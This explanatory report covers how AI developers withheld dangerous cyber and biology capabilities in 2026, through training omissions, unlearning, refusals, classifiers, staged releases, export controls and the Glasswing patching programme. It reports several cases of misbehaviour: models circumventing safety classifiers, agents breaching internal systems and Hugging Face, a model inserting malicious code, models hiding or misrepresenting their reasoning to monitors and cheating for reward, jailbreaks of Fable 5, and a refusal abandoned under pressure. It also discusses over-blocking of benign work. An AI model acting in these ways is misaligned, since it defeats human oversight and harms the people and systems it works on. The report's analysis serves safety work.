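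The results for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, suggest that cyber skill depends heavily on general ability. Anthropic had not optimised Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks either, and attributes whatever cyber skill it has to its general capabilities. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, while the stronger model, with much the same training left out, produced 99. A developer therefore can't conclude from one model that leaving out cyber training will be enough to keep the capability out of the next.

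The omission also delayed the capability by less than the comparison with Mythos 5 suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model from early April, found flaws in 76.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets and averaged 9.90 points out of 16 on ExploitBench. Less than four months later, Opus 5 scored 79.4% and 10.14. The ExploitBench conditions had changed slightly in between, but this probably made little difference, since Opus 4.8's score moved only from 5.45 to 5.56. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Opus 5 on Firefox exploits, with 71% against 52%.

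The gap was even smaller in outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that an early version of Opus 5 performed similarly to both Mythos models in simulated attacks on computer networks. It completed an attack on a mock company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder network that no model had beaten, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any previous model, although it was less consistent in the later stages. These networks had no human defenders, so the results apply more to weakly protected companies than to well-protected ones.

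The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, the institute treated the result as part of a trend in which models gain attack skills as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

Similarly, Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but its Mythos-class models did this better than specialised models built for protein work. The test used a type of virus that carries gene therapies. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict for such a virus, so predicting it is far from designing a dangerous one. But a developer who looked only at the tasks in the training programme would not have expected the models to have this skill.

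A developer can find out which capabilities have come back only by testing, and tests become too easy as models improve. When Mythos Preview was ready, Anthropic found that no existing public benchmark for exploits was hard enough to measure it. ExploitBench appeared soon afterwards. By July, Anthropic had dropped an older test, CyberGym, because the best models were scoring near the maximum. On a test like that, a model with a capability left out would score about the same as one that still had it.

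Leaving out the training may have kept Opus 5 some way behind the most capable model of the day, but it did not hold Opus 5 at any particular level of danger. Anthropic has since found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, so the gap has widened again. But to someone defending a hospital's network, how far an attacker's model is behind the best one matters little if it is good enough to get in.

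### Training a skill away

A developer can try to remove a skill from a model after training it, which researchers call unlearning. A thorough method would save a lot of money, because the developer could train one model on everything and then remove the dangerous skills.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their data filter with one of the stronger methods, known as circuit breaking. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. Circuit breaking needs one set of texts to forget and another to keep. The developer adds small trainable pieces to several layers and trains them so that

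- on the texts to keep, the activations stay as they were
- on the texts to forget, the new activations h′ are at right angles to the old ones h, so that h · h′ = 0

The right angle is meant to remove every trace of the pattern the later layers relied on, so the model can no longer use the knowledge. In a tougher variant, the developer also disturbs the activations during training in ways meant to bring the unwanted behaviour back, and trains the model to resist these disturbances.

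Immediately after treatment, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. Unlike filtering, it also gave models trouble with risky biology questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. This would be useful to a developer worried about models with search tools.

But the treatment wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Companies often use this kind of training to adapt a model to their own documents, so they can remove a safeguard without meaning to. After the same training, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

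Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found in 2023 that later training rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, so they only appear to have changed. If so, making a model unlearn a skill is closer to locking the skill than to leaving it out, even though the developer has altered the weights. If the weights are public, retraining can restore skills that the developer removed.

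Unlearning is also hard to check. A wrong answer on an ordinary exam doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it and fails to produce it. Researchers therefore attack the model to see how much effort it takes to bring the skill back. These attacks can prove that a skill is still there but not that it is gone, since the next researcher may try a better attack.

Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, so O'Brien and colleagues tried both on the same model. The combination resisted several kinds of attack better than either method alone. No model, even with both protections, withstood every attack the researchers tried.

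### Teaching the model to refuse

Nearly every large developer also trains its models to decline harmful requests, using examples and feedback during post-training. This doesn't remove any knowledge. It isn't meant to, because a model that could not recognise a plan to poison someone would be bad at declining to help with it.

Developers can see how much capability remains behind a model's refusals by testing a version without them. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only" and uses it to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. It tested whether the helpful-only version of Opus 5 could run a harmful online influence campaign without human help. That version fell well short of the ability needed, and the finished version refused the tasks.

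If the model can't run the campaign, a user who talks it out of refusing gains little, but if it can and only declined, safety depends on the refusal. A report that a model refused a dangerous task is therefore hard to interpret without the helpful-only result.

Anthropic tests a model's refusals by sending it harmful requests in seven languages and 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Opus 4.8 gave a harmless response to 98.0% of them, or 99.2% with the standing instructions that the model gets on the company's website. The rest, about one request in 50 and one in 120 respectively, got some harmful help. That is good performance for a customer-service product, but not good enough for a capability that could do enormous damage if it got out once, particularly as a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

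Long conversations are a harder test. Anthropic has another AI model play a user who starts innocently and gradually pushes towards something harmful. Opus 4.8 resisted this better than Opus 4.7, and judged requests more by what they would produce than by the reason the user gave. In one case, the simulated user asked for a program to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity, then called it a market research tool. Opus 4.8 refused because the new label did not change what the program did.

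In a small number of conversations about influence operations, though, Opus 4.8 refused correctly and then gave in to sustained pressure, often describing its earlier caution as excessive before helping. A refusal is a judgement that a user can argue against, so it has a weakness that a mechanical speed limiter doesn't.

### Classifiers and the hand-over to a weaker model

A developer can use classifiers, rather than the model the user is talking to, to decide which exchanges to block. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Opus 5 do this in two stages. A probe, a small detector that needs little compute, monitors the model's activations in all traffic for signs of a forbidden subject. If it finds any, it passes the exchange to a larger classifier, itself a language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then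 repeatedly added attacks its automated testers had invented. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with its safeguard classifiers off and on. On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce known software flaws from a description, turning them on cut its success rate from 78.8% to 1.0%. On the Firefox test, working exploits fell from 8.8% of attempts to none. The safeguards were less effective on OSS-Fuzz, where the model still reached the second of five levels on 4.9% of targets, compared with 18.1% without them. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the classifiers account for the whole difference and the model itself kept the capability.

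Anthropic took this furthest with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported, so it contains everything that makes Mythos 5 good at exploits. Customers get that model with restrictions added, much like an e-bike whose software limits a large motor.

Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Fable 5's classifiers look for distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival) and work on building cutting-edge AI. If they find none of these, Fable 5 answers and performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions were in this group.

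If the classifiers flag the request, Anthropic's apps run it again on the weaker Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Constellation Research notes that the conversation then stays with Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, adds that Fable 5 can be set to refuse such requests instead of passing them on.

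Handing a flagged request to Opus 4.8 is gentler than refusing it, since most people who ask about biology want an ordinary answer that Opus 4.8 can give. But the hand-over is only as safe as the weaker model that receives the request. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers catch the requests and pass them on. This is reassuring while Opus 4.8 receives them, because it builds 2 exploits in a test where Mythos 5 builds 132. If Opus 5 replaced it, flagged requests would go to a model that builds 99 in that test.

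Anthropic seems to have allowed for this. In its published tests of Opus 5.5, a later model, it sent blocked biology and AI-development tasks to Opus 5, but still sent blocked cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. A user whose request triggers the cyber classifier therefore gets a model from May 2026, which will fall further behind as each new model improves on the last at everything the classifiers allow. Anthropic will eventually need a newer model that is still weak at hacking, and the results for Opus 5 suggest that such a model will be difficult to make.

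Developers can adjust a block on a capability much more easily than they can add a capability they left out. Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic let it look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, because people who have the source code are more often defenders. Anthropic kept the block on searching finished programs for flaws, which is more common among attackers. Security professionals can apply to have some of the remaining blocks lifted. Anthropic did all this without retraining the model. A developer that had left the skill out would have had to add it for everyone or train a separate model for the professionals.

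Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards by offering outsiders rewards for breaking them. In more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request. One outside partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief first session with the model.

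A thousand hours is a respectable but very small test. If 10,000 people each spend six minutes trying to get past the classifiers on the day of release, they will have matched it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect an attack before anyone uses it on a large scale. It therefore keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The classifiers are thus part of a service, with staff who watch for attacks and repair the gaps.

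Sometimes the model itself tries to get round the safeguards. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it caught the model trying to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Makers of speed limiters don't face this problem, because an engine doesn't look for ways round its limiter. As developers give models longer tasks and more freedom to choose how to do them, safeguards will have to withstand attempts by the model as well as by its user.

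At launch, Fable 5 also had a limit that its users could not see. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when somebody asked for help building highly capable AI, the system made the answer worse, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's activations. One practical argument for hiding such a limit is that people who don't know about it won't try to get past it. But a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was hard or the system had weakened the answer, and may waste weeks on bad advice. After sharp criticism from developers, Anthropic changed the limit so that Fable 5 refuses such requests or hands them to a weaker model, and shows the user which it has done.

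## What happened when AI developers held back whole models?

A developer that can't leave a dangerous skill out of a model, and doesn't trust its safeguards to block it, can hold back the whole model. OpenAI did this with most versions of GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both companies meant to hold the models back only temporarily.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write realistic paragraphs on almost any subject. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company feared that people would use it to produce things like fake news stories, so it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It withheld the rest, including the training data, which Synced (2019) called an unusual step. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5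 November.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, call this staged release. They reasoned, as quoted in VentureBeat, that larger models tend to write more reliable and coherent text, so OpenAI could study a smaller model before deciding what to do with a larger one. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said in advance that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

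The weakness of the method is that people may misuse a model only once it writes well enough to be worth the effort, so a few months with little misuse of a small model are weak evidence about a larger one. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

OpenAI also lost control of the timing. It held back its version of GPT-2 for nine months, but two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a close copy with 1.5 billion weights after six months, in August 2019. Training the copy took roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

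When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that people found the model's text convincing, that users could adapt the model for misuse, and that machine-written text was hard to detect. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated people could build such models without its help.

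GPT-2 may have been a false alarm, as people often say, but OpenAI would have seen much the same thing if attackers had been slow to adopt the model or had used it without anyone noticing. Unnoticed use is hard to rule out because OpenAI had just found that text generated by the model is difficult to detect.

MIT Technology Review collected reactions at the time. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and OpenAI was creating one. Clark's argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, because if developers need practice at holding models back, they can get it with a fairly harmless model.

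### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. Staff began using the first early version on 24 February 2026.

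In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. In the system card, it gave these dual-use skills as the main reason. Its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure it had, though early versions had occasionally taken reckless actions.

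Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it publicly. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, and its terms allowed the partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

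Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it described its eventual goal as enabling users "to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed better safeguards, which it planned to test on a less dangerous Opus model. The delay in releasing such models was meant to give defenders a head start and Anthropic time to develop those safeguards.

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement and 105 days after staff began using the first version of Mythos Preview.

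The two dates are uncomfortably close, but that doesn't mean Anthropic was careless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. With Fable 5, Anthropic switched from restricting access to a whole model to blocking some of its skills.

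### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm calls it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

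The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restriction on foreigners also shut out Americans, including the defenders using Mythos 5. Even a reliable check would not have stopped an American attacker from using the models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

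If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge, and officials could not have known on 12 June how much the technique could get the models to do. A government can also reverse the suspension of a hosted model, so it was defensible to act first and investigate afterwards. Still, shutting down two models over a skill that much weaker models also had did little to protect anyone.

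Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed this. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

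Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first of these.

### How many flaws did defenders fix?

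Project Glasswing produced two sets of numbers that are easy to confuse. One set comes from the partners' searches of their own software, and the other from Anthropic's use of the model to scan open-source programs. Anyone can read the code of these programs, and volunteers often maintain them.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's update did not include a total for how many of these flaws the partners had fixed. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

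The open-source figures are much more detailed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the May counts, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
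| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent maintainers six or seven new reports for every flaw they patched between the two dates, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models, so it is hard to say how much of the work needed a Mythos-class model.

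The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, assumed the 1,596 reports were among the partners' 10,000 flaws and concluded that less than 1% of all the flaws found had been fixed. The partners' flaws are a separate set, so the share actually fixed could be much higher.

Anthropic gives some good reasons for the low number of patches. Researchers normally give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public, and in May most reports were newer than that. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By June, Anthropic was planning to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

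Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The flaws in the companies' code may have been easier ones, but the comparison suggests that there was a greater shortage of people to fix flaws than of models to find them.

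Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is the project's most persistent critic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes. Poireault (2026) reports the same figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, while the 629 comes from its dashboard. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September and could not explain it. Maintainers had patched between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them, depending on which source is right.

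Garrity (2026) also doubts how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* reports that Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave only 51.3% of them such ratings. Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. Outside firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and found that 91% were real but only 62% were that serious.

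Another of Garrity's arguments is weaker. He traced 442 entries in the public register of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them, which he takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But if defenders find and repair a flaw first, attackers should have little chance to use it. As with GPT-2, we would expect few attacks whether the precaution worked or was never needed.

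The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic releases too few details for anyone to check its data. He also says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's results are hard to reconcile with that claim, at least when Mythos is compared with Anthropic's earlier models, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. His complaint about the missing details is fairer, particularly for the partners' flaws.

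### How soon did others catch up?

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a similar model without effective safeguards. Anthropic expected that to happen fairly quickly. In April it wrote that such skills would spread before long, and in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

It took less than three months for another leading company to offer a model comparable to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, was available by June, when Anthropic used it to check Amazon's findings. Anthropic's Opus 5, which went on sale in July, found flaws about as often as Mythos Preview. But attackers can use these models only with the developers' safeguards in place.

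Open-weight models matter more here because users can remove their safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put these models' lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If that lag is counted from 7 April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or early November. Outsiders also took six months to copy GPT-2, though the similarity is a coincidence.

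In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of only about three months between the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best closed models available to the public. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, since Raschka measured general ability and open-weight models may be weaker at hacking. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so if a company withholds its best model, open-weight models look closer to the lead than they are.

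Anthropic therefore held back the whole model for much less time than open-weight models probably needed to catch up. This makes the release of Fable 5 easier to defend than it would seem from the 63 days alone. As long as its classifiers worked, the public launch gave attackers little help, and defenders could keep patching until attackers could download a comparable model, probably around October.

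By that measure, the open-source part of Glasswing did not use the time well. At the start of November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch, and Anthropic had nearly 33,000 more possible flaws that it had not reported. Many of those will turn out to be minor or not flaws at all, but other people can find them too. Garrity notes that Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but the rest suggest that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic works through its queue.

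The delay helped the partners more than it helped the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The partners had staff to make repairs and, in many cases, weeks of access before the April announcement. The volunteers got thousands of reports and relatively little help with them. A longer delay would have helped them only if someone had also provided more people to write patches. The delay also gave Anthropic time to build and test its classifiers.

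### OpenAI's delays in 2026

Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that, after its dispute with Anthropic, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of security concerns. OpenAI limited the release at first. The request was not an order, but it came just after a competitor had lost its two best products overnight. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions about models.

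In August OpenAI voluntarily slowed the release of Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason to slow the release and did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly anyway. Only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber skills at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had held back the whole model while it was unsure of the danger. Now, like Anthropic before it, the company was withholding only one of the model's skills, which is easier when a developer knows which skill is dangerous.

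OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a different reason. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

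### When the model itself is the danger

The worry with Mythos Preview was mainly how customers might use it, rather than how the model itself might behave, which was the worry with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer can deal with dangerous customers by choosing who gets access, but a model may misbehave even when an honest user gives it a harmless task. The danger then depends on how capable the model is, how often it misbehaves and what it can access. Inside an AI company, that may include the company's own code and the training of its next model.

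Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not use. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. In one, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic gave only to trusted partners, and vetting those partners could not have prevented such behaviour.

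Developers may also use a model internally without releasing it. In August Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2. Staff used it heavily for programming, for longer tasks that it carried out on its own, and for generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell, so an unreleased model isn't necessarily one that the company considers too dangerous. But heavy internal use matters more to the risk of misbehaviour than the lack of a public release.

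Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that by November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

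Mills describes two reasons for the concern. First, developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a developer could test such a model for months and still not know whether it was safe, which would make waiting much less useful.

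These accounts come from anonymous employees, and those worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But the companies did not dismiss the accounts. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more time for security.

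If misuse is the only worry, internal use is a reasonable compromise, because a company can share what a model produces without sharing the model. Anthropic did this with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which one of its mathematicians found with an unreleased version of Claude. A computer can check a proof like that line by line, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Most of the work that an AI company gives its models, such as writing the software that will train and monitor the next one, can't be checked that way.

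## What does withholding cost?

When a developer withholds a dangerous capability, people who would have done no harm with it lose it too. In 2026, most complaints came from users whose ordinary work had set off a safety classifier. Critics also object that restricted access leaves many organisations unprotected, and that models kept inside AI companies give those companies too much power.

### Harmless requests that trigger a block

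Requests near the boundary between what a classifier allows and what it blocks are hard to judge. Anthropic blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look innocent. It also makes some jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier receives an answer to a request in the margin, which was probably harmless anyway.

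A wider safety margin gives more protection but blocks more ordinary work. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5's cyber safeguards sorts requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing exploits, low-risk dual use, and benign use. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories, and they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests. They are not meant to block benign work such as debugging, log analysis and responding to an attack, but they block some of it too.

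Fewer than 5% of Fable 5's early sessions involved a hand-over to a weaker model, but Tech Jacks Solutions points out that this average means little to people whose work triggers the classifiers. Suppose 3% of sessions are about security or biology and the classifiers hand over every one. The average would still be below 5%, but security staff and biologists would never get Fable 5's help with their work.

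According to an article on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics, but the system passed these routine tasks to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported similar complaints about coding, biology research and the development of AI models.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that the new model's classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the trigger rate on one coding benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, while the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered there. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Opus 5 search source code for flaws, so the lower rate doesn't show how much better the classifiers have become at telling harmless requests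 from harmful ones.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. Two months later, it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut biology hand-overs by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People can now ask about their lab results or study for an exam. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

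Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. If the danger justified holding Fable 5 back, a clumsy classifier was an improvement for nearly everyone, since programmers and lawyers got the model sooner and biologists were no worse off than before. This argument won't satisfy a critic who thinks Anthropic should have released the model without the blocks.

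### Why most alarms are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if hardly anyone is trying to misuse the model. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged requests that really are harmful is then

pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The first row below uses rates from *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), which tested safeguards for AI models used in the life sciences. The other two rows are invented.

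| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7% | 60 | 66,993 | 1,117 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 1 |

If about one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones blocks about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

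Stopping one attack may be worth a hundred false alarms, but the developer should also ask how many more false alarms the last bit of margin adds. Suppose a wider margin raises the share of harmful requests caught from 98% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests flagged from 0.5% to 1%. If 100 in every million requests are harmful, the wider margin stops one more harmful request and about 5,000 more harmless ones. At two minutes per false alarm, users lose about 170 hours, or a month of one person's work. That is clearly worth it to prevent a biological weapon but clearly not to prevent a phishing email, so a developer should set a wider margin for biology than for most cyber requests. Handing flagged requests to a weaker model also reduces the time lost.

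### Locked out during an attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

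In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. Delangue's business depends on open models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

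Sacks's principle is closer to Anthropic's policy than it sounds. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and thinks it is useful for Fable 5 to find and fix the rest. But the safety margin also blocks many tasks that an open-weight model can do, which inconveniences defenders without depriving attackers of anything.

Hugging Face itself said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data from leaving the company. That is sound advice for a company with engineers and suitable hardware, but a small clinic is unlikely to have either.

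### Getting verified in advance

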